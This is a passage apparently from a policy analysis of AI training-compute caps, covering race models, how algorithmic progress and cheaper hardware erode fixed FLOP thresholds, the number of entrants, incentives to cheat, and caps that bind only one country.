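λ < (1 − g)(α − β),

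and no stable agreement to go slowly is possible below that level, since either firm can secure the racing payoff by itself.

A firm loses more by slowing down when its rival always races, because the rival doesn't slow with it. The firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids a risk of λ, so it remains an equilibrium for both firms to race until λ exceeds (1 − g)α. Between the two levels, the firms may race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. Above (1 − g)α, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not.

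With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two levels are 0.5 and 1, so either outcome is possible at a risk of 0.8. If compute freed by a cap raised the speed of safety research to 0.7, the levels would fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium at that risk (own calculation). When safety research is faster, a firm that restrains itself to keep pace with it gives up less growth.

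In this model, firms can restrain themselves even when neither has a lead. The laggard races until it catches up, and the leader lets it, either by pausing or by advancing only as fast as safety work does. The two then advance together. But if safety work is too far behind the frontier, the leader races forever because it would lose too much by waiting. A temporary cap could help in that case by holding the frontier still until safety work is close enough for firms to restrain themselves.

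Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's models only when they are deployed, some time after they are built. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds. With the same values as before, firms can tolerate a delay about seven times as long when the risk is 0.9 as when it is 0.6 (own calculation). Reports on internal models would therefore make restraint easier to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues would expect the same information to intensify a close race. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see.

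*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe would hit everyone no matter who deploys first, so it cancels out when a player compares moving now with waiting. This result requires a race in which second place is worth nothing. A company in second place still has customers to lose, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to commercial competition. The winner-take-all model may fit better if the rivals are governments that each fear domination.

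### When erasing the lead changes safety investment

The models disagree mainly because they assume different things about the cost of precautions and whether rivals can respond. These are the conditions to check before predicting what a cap will do.

| Effect of erasing the lead | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Lowers safety investment | Precautions cost performance, a small advantage decides the race, and rivals can't respond to each other in time. The danger is greatest if the cap counts safety compute. |
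| Raises it | A capable laggard was cutting corners because it expected to lose, or the cap is tight, covers only capability work and leaves both developers with compute that they choose to use on safety. |
| Leaves it unchanged | An enforced law fixes how much safety work each developer does, or the remaining lead is still large enough for full caution. |

More than one row can apply at once. For example, the leader may cut its safety budget because it has less to lose, while the laggard raises its own. The overall effect on safety then depends on which of them is more likely to build the dangerous model.

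Legislators can choose what the cap counts, even though they can't control how much rivals fear losing or how hard capable models are to make safe. A cap on capability work with a separate minimum for safety prevents developers from competing by cutting safety compute, although auditors would still have to tell the two kinds of work apart. A single limit on all compute is easier to enforce, but any compute a developer spends on safety then leaves less for capability work and sets it back in the race. This disadvantage is greatest when the cap has made the developers equal.

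## Estimate how long a fixed cap lasts as algorithms improve

Slowing the race with a compute cap gives safety researchers time only while the cap keeps models below the capability level that worries the regulator. A fixed cap holds FLOP constant, but developers learn to do more with the same FLOP every year. Eventually they can stay within the cap and still train the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

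### The erosion formula

Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of a each year. After t years, a developer that trains at a fixed cap of C FLOP has effective compute of

C × a^t,

with the methods in use when the cap began as the reference. If the cap starts d times below the frontier, developers regain the original frontier when a^t = d, so

t = ln(d)/ln(a).

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the cap is a tenth of the frontier's training compute, developers have 30 per cent of the original frontier's effective compute after one year and 90 per cent after two. They match the original frontier after ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, years.

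The answer depends heavily on the value of *a*. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies that range to a cap tenfold below the frontier and to two proposed ceilings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would set the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, and another of the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would set it at 10²⁵ FLOP. The frontier here is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the training compute of Grok 4.

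| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap tenfold below the frontier | Cap of 10²⁵ FLOP | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 5.6 years | 9.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 1.0 year | 1.6 years |

(Own calculations of the time until models trained at the cap match the original frontier.)

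To hold effective compute constant, a regulator must divide the cap each year by *a*, the annual factor of algorithmic progress. At threefold progress, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP must fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. At tenfold progress, it must fall to 10²³ after three years, and a run that size would cost only about $225,000 at the earlier price (own calculation).

Inspectors would also have to watch ever smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 but only about 1,000 in 2024 if algorithms improve threefold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that compute rules will become unworkable at some point if progress continues, for instance once a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

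### How researchers measure the rate

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same amount of training compute, so they give an idea of what a cap fixed at that level would have allowed. The later model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match it, and derives a yearly efficiency gain of between twofold and fivefold.

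Larger studies collect the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Some pick a level of capability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it fell. Others fit an equation that relates compute, date and capability. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) points out that the familiar estimate of threefold progress a year covers only pretraining and rests on data from 2012 to 2023. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) puts overall progress at about 4.5-fold a year but progress in predicting text alone at somewhat less than threefold, partly because companies had shifted their focus to reinforcement learning and better data.

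*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both as the fall in compute needed for a given capability and as the rise in capability at a given amount of compute. The second measure is closer to what happens under a fixed cap.

| Source | Estimated yearly gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data, 2012–2023 | 3-fold (range 1.5 to 64) |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | 4.5-fold |
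| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2-fold for runs of 10²³ FLOP |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-, 10- or 20-fold, depending on the method |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold; expects 20-fold (range 2 to 200) |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |

These ranges are wide because developers rarely publish their training compute and popular tests soon become too easy to separate new models. Comparing just two models can also mislead. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out about a month apart with a fivefold difference in compute, most of which presumably reflects a difference between the two companies. Treating the whole gap as a month's progress would imply a gain of more than 200 million-fold a year. Epoch AI relays a criticism that ignoring differences between companies could make one of its own estimates of the growth rate up to nine times too high.

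MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. That is the right rate for estimating when developers will regain the original frontier, because they can train on the output of larger models that already exist. It is probably too fast for progress beyond that frontier. Epoch AI notes that copying a larger model reduces the compute needed for a given capability but doesn't make the copy more capable than the larger model. Under a worldwide cap, nobody would be training larger models to copy.

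These figures are separate from the falling cost of using a finished model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which implies that each chip did about 1.8 times as much of this work (own calculation). A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which may raise its training compute. A regulator can therefore learn very little from falling prices about how fast a training cap erodes.

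### Progress when runs stop growing

Most measurements of algorithmic progress come from years in which training runs were growing quickly, so they may overstate progress under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the past decade's gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which improves efficiency far more in large runs than in small ones. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they think the total gain over the decade could be as little as 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, a cap tenfold below the frontier would last 7.7 years (own calculation). Proposed caps are all far above 10¹⁶ FLOP, but the result suggests that a tighter cap may erode more slowly as well as start further from the frontier.

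Evidence from 2026 suggests that a fixed cap may not last as long as earlier trends implied. Epoch AI observes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. OpenAI has published figures for 13 of its models on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

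That comparison needs some care because the loss can fall through larger runs as well as better methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models improved a great deal through post-training in that period. OpenAI also concedes that it measured the loss on a small amount of text.

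METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimates that the company is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, though the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

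If compute and efficiency used to contribute equally to progress, and the total pace doubles while compute grows no faster, the contribution from efficiency must have tripled. A threefold yearly gain would then become 27-fold, and the cap that lasted 2.1 years would last about eight months (own calculation). The equal split is a guess, but under any split, a cap on compute erodes faster than the headline doubling implies if all the acceleration comes from efficiency.

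### How a cap changes the rate

The cap itself affects how fast algorithms improve. Better methods are worth more to a developer under a nominal cap than in an uncapped race, and a limit on single runs leaves plenty of compute for experiments. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on pretraining alone would also give developers more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

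However, some improvements are hard to find without large runs. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, though it became very important for GPT-5. Other ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a developer that can't run large experiments may spend years on methods that don't work.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* projects that, if past trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that uses a significant amount of compute will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. A limit of that size on a research project's total compute would rule out about half of these innovations. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on single runs would obstruct far fewer, and it would also strengthen the incentive to look for better methods, which could easily outweigh the obstruction.

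Algorithmic progress under a limit also affects how much effective compute jumps when the limit ends. Suppose each FLOP does nine times as much after two years. Under a nominal cap set at a tenth of the original frontier, models would by then have reached 0.9 times that frontier's effective compute. If the cap ended and developers returned to frontier-sized runs, they would reach 9 times the original frontier, a tenfold jump. A limit on effective compute would have held them at 0.1 times the original frontier, so removing it would allow a ninetyfold jump (own calculation).

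*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this unused progress an overhang. Rivals could steal it, or a company that broke the rule could use it to catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour limits, because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from the later jump, and because governments might lift the limits gradually or never. They would prefer to restrict algorithmic research as well, which the draft treaty would do. Restricting that research is the only direct way to lower a.

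### How a fixed threshold drifts

As developers spend more, ordinary models cross a fixed threshold, while better methods make the models below it more capable. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010. A company that trains at a twentieth of the threshold and increases its training compute at that pace crosses the threshold in 2.2 years (own calculation). By then, its models may be far behind the frontier.

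Raising the threshold exempts such companies but misses more of the capable models, and lowering it does the opposite. When a threshold makes both errors, changing it can't correct both, so it needs a second test, such as revenue or measured capability.

The second kind of drift became obvious on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A commenter on backslashN's post quotes Sam McCandlish as writing on X that these included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that capabilities could advance faster as AI takes over more of the algorithms research, even if training runs hardly grow.

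California's 10²⁶ threshold had been in force for less than a year when McCandlish warned that a threshold at that level could miss capable models. According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported the law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

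The statement doesn't show that 10²⁶ was once a good measure of the frontier. The figure in President Biden's October 2023 order was about five times the compute of GPT-4, and its drafters may have expected the next generation of models to cross it. Some did, but others advanced the frontier while staying below it. Cutting the threshold to 10²⁵ would fully offset the algorithmic progress of the 3.1 years since the order only if efficiency had grown about 2.1-fold a year, which is near the low end of the estimates. If efficiency had grown threefold a year, the equivalent threshold would be about 3 × 10²⁴ (own calculation).

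The news also matters for *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would publish algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN worries that much smaller clusters may already be enough. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If they still take more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a long pause is possible, but with less room for error than the plan assumes.

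### Fixed, scheduled and revised caps

Legislators can leave a cap fixed, write yearly reductions into the law, or let a regulator revise it. If the cap falls by a factor of s each year, effective compute grows by a factor of a/s each year instead of a. The table compares the three choices after three years when the law schedules a threefold yearly cut but algorithms may improve at a different rate.

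| Rule | 2-fold progress | 3-fold progress | 10-fold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 8 | 27 | 1,000 |
| Cap divided by 3 every year | 0.3 | 1 | 37 |
| Cap revised every year to match progress, just before the third revision | 2 | 3 | 10 |

(Own calculations of permitted effective compute, with the starting level as 1.)

A schedule needs no annual estimate and gives lobbyists fewer occasions to intervene, but its errors accumulate. A regulator with good information does better if it acts often enough. To keep the drift below a factor of two, it would have to revise the cap about every seven and a half months if algorithms improve threefold a year, and every three and a half months if they improve tenfold (own calculation). California's legislature would struggle to keep that pace, but the European Commission has a better chance because it can change the EU threshold by delegated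 act. A sensible compromise would be a scheduled cut that takes effect unless the regulator finds evidence against it, so that the regulator's delays don't loosen the cap.

The regulator also needs evidence of algorithmic progress, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes to get by testing models from the smaller training runs it would permit and monitor. If models of a given size kept improving despite the research ban, officials would see this and could lower the thresholds. The low ceiling also leaves a margin for progress they fail to prevent.

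In the running example, caps that cost between $2.4 billion and $3 billion to use in full raise total spending. A cap that started above that range and fell steadily by a factor of three a year would pass through it in about ten weeks (own calculation).

A limit on pretraining loss would not have to be lowered as algorithms improve, because a developer with better methods reaches the same loss with fewer FLOP. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits of this kind. As Kaplan describes them, developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. But pretraining loss doesn't measure the capability a model gains in post-training. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for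 post-training alone to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. They add that developers could manipulate the measure. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinitely bad loss. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

### What developers do before a revision

If a cap falls to a third of its level on 1 January, a run that finishes in December may use three times as much compute as one that starts a few weeks later. Developers would then train just before each cut and keep improving those models afterwards. Small monthly cuts remove most of this incentive. A cap that falls to a third over a year falls by about 9 per cent a month. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer that waits a month loses nothing, because its methods improve enough to offset the cut (own calculation).

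Lifland and colleagues warn that companies facing a pause might also generate training data in advance and use it when training resumes. The draft treaty addresses a related problem by limiting further post-training of existing large models to 10²³ FLOP. A developer that expects the cap to rise will keep spare chips and unpublished methods ready, which makes the jump larger when the cap rises.

When regulators revise a cap in response to measured progress, developers may hide that progress to avoid a stricter limit. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It is strongest when each company has its own allowance, because a leader that admits its methods are three times as efficient as a laggard's loses two-thirds of its FLOP, which erases its advantage. If everyone has the same nominal cap, the cut applies to the laggard too, and the leader keeps its threefold advantage. The leader would still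 lose sales if its models became less capable, but disclosure would threaten its lead much less. The laggard may therefore object most strongly to a common cut, since it would lose compute because of another company's progress.

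## Count the entrants as hardware gets cheaper

Better algorithms let developers do more with the FLOP a fixed ceiling permits, while cheaper hardware lets more developers afford those FLOP. A rule that caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP may hold back only a handful of companies in its first year, but as the price of compute falls, others can pay for a run of that size and compete on equal terms.

### The falling price of a FLOP

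Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate, the hardware cost of reaching a fixed compute ceiling halves every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

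| Ceiling | Cost of a run now | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.25 million | $310,000 | $42,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $225 million | $31 million | $4.2 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $2.25 billion | $310 million | $42 million |

(Own calculations from the earlier price of $225 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, falling at Epoch AI's central rate.)

Epoch AI's figures use purchase prices and the chips' peak speeds, but rents have recently risen. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rate in October at $3.53, above the $2.74 paid in actual deals. At $2.74 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $308 million (own calculation). Part of the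 problem is memory, whose price has risen sharply because of demand for AI, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. The long-run trend is probably the better guide for a ceiling meant to last many years, but a shortage can interrupt it.

### From two entrants to five

Without a cap, only the two developers with the highest prize values spend anything in Che and Gale's auction. A cheap enough cap brings in others. If k developers all train at a cap that costs m, each wins with probability 1/k. The weakest of them, with prize value v(k), stays in the race if v(k)/k is more than m. If another developer joined, it would win with probability 1/(k + 1), so it stays out if v(k+1)/(k + 1) is less than m. Che and Gale therefore find that k developers train at the cap when

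v(k+1)/(k + 1) < m < v(k)/k,

and that together they spend k × m.

Suppose four more developers could join the race between the leader and the laggard, and the six prizes are worth $10, $6, $4, $3, $2.4 and $1.8 billion. The second developer trains at the cap if doing so costs less than 6/2 = $3 billion, the third if it costs less than 4/3 = $1.33 billion, and the next three if it costs less than $0.75, $0.48 and $0.3 billion respectively. Training at a cap of 1.24 × 10²⁷ FLOP costs $2.8 billion at the earlier price, so at first only the leader and the laggard train.

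| Cost of the ceiling | Years until it costs this | Entrants | Each one's chance of winning | Total spending | Total compute used, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 5.6 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 3 | 33% | 3.6 | 3.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 4 | 25% | 2.8 | 5.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 0.4 | 4.9 | 5 | 20% | 2.0 | 6.2 × 10²⁷ |

(Own calculations, in billions of dollars, with hardware improving by 49 per cent a year.)

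Total compute rises two and a half times because five developers now train models as large as the law allows, but total spending falls by almost two-thirds.

Total spending can jump when a cheaper ceiling lets another developer enter. When the cost of the ceiling drops from $1.4 billion to $1.3 billion, a third developer enters and the total rises from $2.8 billion to $3.9 billion. In this example, these jumps never take spending back above the uncapped $4.8 billion, because k developers together can't spend more than v(k), the value the kth developer places on winning, and the third developer values winning at only $4 billion. If the third developer valued it at $5.5 billion, a ceiling that cost between $1.6 billion and $1.83 billion would raise total spending above the uncapped level (own calculation). A cap that starts out too expensive or too cheap to intensify a two-developer race may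 therefore intensify the race later, if several developers are about equally strong.

When rivals are that similar, the model doesn't always determine which of them will enter. Che and Gale note that a slightly weaker developer may train at the cap while a stronger one stays out. If two developers value the prize at $6 billion and $5.5 billion, and training at the cap costs $2.5 billion, either could be the leader's only rival, because the other would then lose money by joining (own calculation). A forecast of how many developers will enter is therefore more reliable than a forecast of which ones.

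Allowing for luck in training doesn't change the result much. In the simple Tullock contest, three of the six developers compete even without a cap, because a small budget always has some chance of winning. Capping each developer's total spending at $400 million raises the number of competitors to five and cuts total spending from $3.9 billion to $2 billion (own calculation). Differences in the developers' methods would keep more of them out, but when reaching the cap costs less, a smaller chance of winning is enough to justify entering. At $400 million, the developer with a prize value of $2.4 billion enters if it expects more than a one-in-six chance of winning.

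### Why large budgets stop mattering

Falling prices don't normally erase large developers' lead. Pilz and colleagues argue that cheaper hardware and better algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model. A developer with a large budget discovers a new capability first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it some years later, and individuals eventually reach it too, but by then the large developer has moved on to something better.

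At today's price, a developer that spends $2.8 billion on a run can buy 1.24 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and one that spends $700 million can buy 3.1 × 10²⁶. When compute costs a quarter as much, they can buy 5 × 10²⁷ and 1.24 × 10²⁷. The smaller developer can then train the model that only its rival could afford before, but the rival still has four times as much compute.

A ceiling of C FLOP changes this. In Pilz and colleagues' notation, an investment of i dollars now buys a usable compute budget of

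b = min(f_h(i), C),

where f_h is the price-performance of hardware. Once a developer can afford C, cheaper chips no longer improve its model. With a ceiling of 1.24 × 10²⁷ FLOP, both developers in the comparison end up with runs of the same size, and the richer one has $2.1 billion that it can't use to make its run bigger. The access effect continues for everyone who has yet to reach the ceiling. Better algorithms still improve the models trained there, but they favour a large developer only if it keeps them to itself. Smaller developers can therefore catch up, as they do where performance has a natural limit, even if larger models would still be much more useful.

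Defence gets harder when other developers catch up with the leaders. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their superior models to protect others, for instance by finding software weaknesses before less capable models can exploit them. Under a ceiling, the defender's model may be no better than the attacker's. The defender could still run more copies of it, which would probably help against cyberattacks. It would help less in biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker one.

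### How many developers can reach the thresholds

In 2020, only two models had taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train. In 2023 alone, developers released over 40 such models, according to Epoch AI. That growth came from larger budgets as well as cheaper chips, but it shows how quickly models above a fixed compute threshold can become common.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them (own count). The other developers included Mistral, Huawei and the oil company Aramco. Epoch's list had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

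Forecasts count models, so they overstate the number of companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models did not exceed 10²⁶ makes the lower end of that range more plausible. But Epoch AI projects 61 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2030 even if investment in the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion.

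A threshold that moves with the frontier covers a much steadier number of models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* has a median forecast of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. That number stays steady only if the largest run keeps growing. A worldwide ceiling would stop that growth, and models would accumulate just below the ceiling.

Far more developers may be able to train at a ceiling than would choose to. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most compute. Each had the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100s at the end of 2025, enough for a run of 1.24 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three months if it used every chip (own calculation). So five developers could already train at a ceiling where the example has only two entrants. New entrants wouldn't necessarily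 have to build data centres, since OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies. But in early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that providers had no chips left to rent on demand.

Hardware is hardly an obstacle at lower ceilings. About 5,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, and 500 can perform 10²⁴. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴, even the hundredth entrant would break even with a prize value of $225 million, and after five years of falling hardware prices, a prize value of about $31 million would be enough (own calculation).

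### More sites to inspect

Inspectors of very large training runs would start with an advantage, because a few owners hold most of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems, finds that companies held over 80 per cent of total performance in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019, and that about three-quarters of the total was in the United States.

A developer that wants to hide a training run can split it across several less conspicuous sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a run that needs 100,000 H100s and spreads it over 20 data centres with 5,000 each. If this added 30 per cent to the cost, a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford it. As chips improve, each site needs fewer of them for the same run.

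Some proposals therefore cover small installations. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals including two that would require licences or monitoring above 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly the performance of 100 or 1,000 H100s. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 per chip, 100 H100s cost $2.6 million. The same performance in GB300s costs about $1.1 million (own calculation), so the number of buyers who need watching will keep growing.

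Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use a fixed compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it is reasonable for a reporting rule, which is supposed to identify frontier models, but it would defeat the purpose of a ceiling meant to keep dangerous models from existing.

### More to gain from cheating

Each new entrant also makes it more tempting to break the ceiling. When k developers tie at the limit, each expects to win v/k. One that secretly trains slightly more wins the whole of v, so cheating gains it

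v × (1 − 1/k).

As the number of entrants rises from two to five, this gain grows from $5 billion to $8 billion for the leader and from $3 billion to $4.8 billion for the laggard. If a cheat who is caught loses only the prize, inspectors have to catch more than half of cheats to deter two entrants, but more than 80 per cent to deter five (own calculation). Heavier penalties would lower both percentages.

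More developers might also attempt a hidden run. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of completing one undetected, the chance that none did would be 81 per cent with two developers and 59 per cent with five. Inspectors also have to watch the developers that stay out of the race. When training at the ceiling costs $2.8 billion, the third developer has no reason to do it, because it would probably lose. But it values winning at $4 billion, so it would gain $1.2 billion by secretly training just above the ceiling (own calculation).

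When more developers enter, the agreement may also lose its most important supporter, the leader. With only one rival, the leader did better under a cap that cost less than $1 billion to reach than with no cap at all. With six developers, the leader expects $4 billion without a cap and does worse under any cap low enough to make the entrants tie, because a cap low enough to save it much money also brings in more rivals (own calculation). The newcomers gain, since they would have won nothing in the uncapped race. In practice the leader might still value the agreement for its safety, although more competing firms can also mean more risk, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

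Pilz and colleagues expect a collective pause to work only while few developers can build the dangerous models. A longer pause would probably need worldwide coordination and strict oversight of compute, and they doubt even these measures could fully control the spread.

A regulator can't keep both the number of entrants and the capability of models constant by adjusting the ceiling alone. It would have to raise the ceiling by about half each year to offset cheaper hardware, but lower it to offset better algorithms. If it cut the ceiling threefold a year, the cost of reaching it would fall about 4.5-fold a year, and the number of entrants in the example would rise from two to five in about 16 months instead of five years (own calculation). Limiting the number of developers would take a separate rule, such as a fixed number of training licences, which would also protect the licence holders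 from new competitors.

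## Examine a cap that binds only one country

A national cap binds domestic developers but not their foreign rivals, whereas the leader and the laggard in the earlier examples faced the same limit. A rule that helps domestic laggards catch up with the leader may therefore also let a foreign developer pass them all. How likely that is depends mostly on whether the foreign developer can advance on its own or mainly copies the leader.

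### Companies compete inside countries that also compete

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes overlapping races among states, companies and researchers, but models each country as a single player. Economists call competition both between and within groups a two-level contest. In *Group Competition for Rents* (Katz and Tokatlidu, 1996), two groups compete for a prize, and the winning group's members then compete over who gets it. *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization* (Wärneryd, 1998) found that such an arrangement wastes less effort than a single contest among everyone.

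Suppose four equal companies compete for a prize worth 10, and luck matters as in the simple Tullock contest. In a single contest, they spend 7.5 in total. If instead two companies are in each of two countries and the countries compete first, the winning pair will then spend 5 competing with each other, leaving each company an expected gain of only 2.5. Because that gain is small, the companies spend only 1.25 in total on the contest between countries, and total spending across both contests falls to 6.25 (own calculation).

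In this model, a rule that ended only domestic competition would strengthen the country that adopted it. Each of its companies would expect 5 from a national victory instead of 2.5, so they would try harder abroad, and the country's chance of winning would rise from 50 to 67 per cent (own calculation). A compute cap would also limit their effort abroad, because a company uses the same AI model against domestic and foreign competitors.

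This happens in the all-pay auction if the leader and the laggard, with prize values of $10 billion and $6 billion, are in the same country and a foreign developer has a prize value of $4 billion. Without a cap, the foreign developer stays out, since only the two developers with the highest values compete. Without the foreign developer, a $2 billion cap on the domestic developers would give each an even chance of winning. But the foreign developer can now guarantee a win by spending slightly more than $2 billion, which leaves it a gain of almost $2 billion. It wins 95 per cent of the time and the domestic leader wins the other 5 per cent. The domestic laggard, which the cap would otherwise have helped, drops out (own calculation).

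Luck makes this effect much smaller at moderate caps. In the simple Tullock contest, the foreign developer wins 3 per cent of the time without a cap and 8 per cent when each domestic developer may spend at most $2 billion. If the domestic limit is $225 million, the foreign developer wins 66 per cent of the time (own calculation).

### The leader capped and its rival free

Now suppose the leader has no domestic competitor and the laggard is foreign. The cap limits the leader's spending to $2 billion but does not limit the laggard's.

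The rival can win for certain by spending 2 (strictly, slightly more), which leaves it 6 − 2 = 4. The leader can't guarantee itself anything, and its expected gain is zero. If G(b) is the probability that the rival spends b or less, then for any b below 2

10 × G(b) − b = 0, so G(b) = b/10.

The rival therefore spends less than 2 only 20 per cent of the time, and goes just past the leader's limit the other 80 per cent. It must also gain 4 from every budget it uses, so the leader's lottery satisfies

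6 × L(b) − b = 4, which means L(b) = 2/3 + b/6.

At b = 0 this gives 2/3, so the leader stays out two-thirds of the time. When it enters, it can win only if the rival has spent less than 2, which has a probability of 0.2, and then it wins half the time. Its overall chance of winning is 1/3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 3 per cent, compared with 70 per cent without a cap.

| Cap on the leader alone | Leader wins | Leader's average spending | Rival's average spending | Total |
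|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 21% | 2.1 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 13% | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.225 (10²⁶ FLOP) | 0.04% | 0.004 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

(Own calculations, in billions of dollars.)

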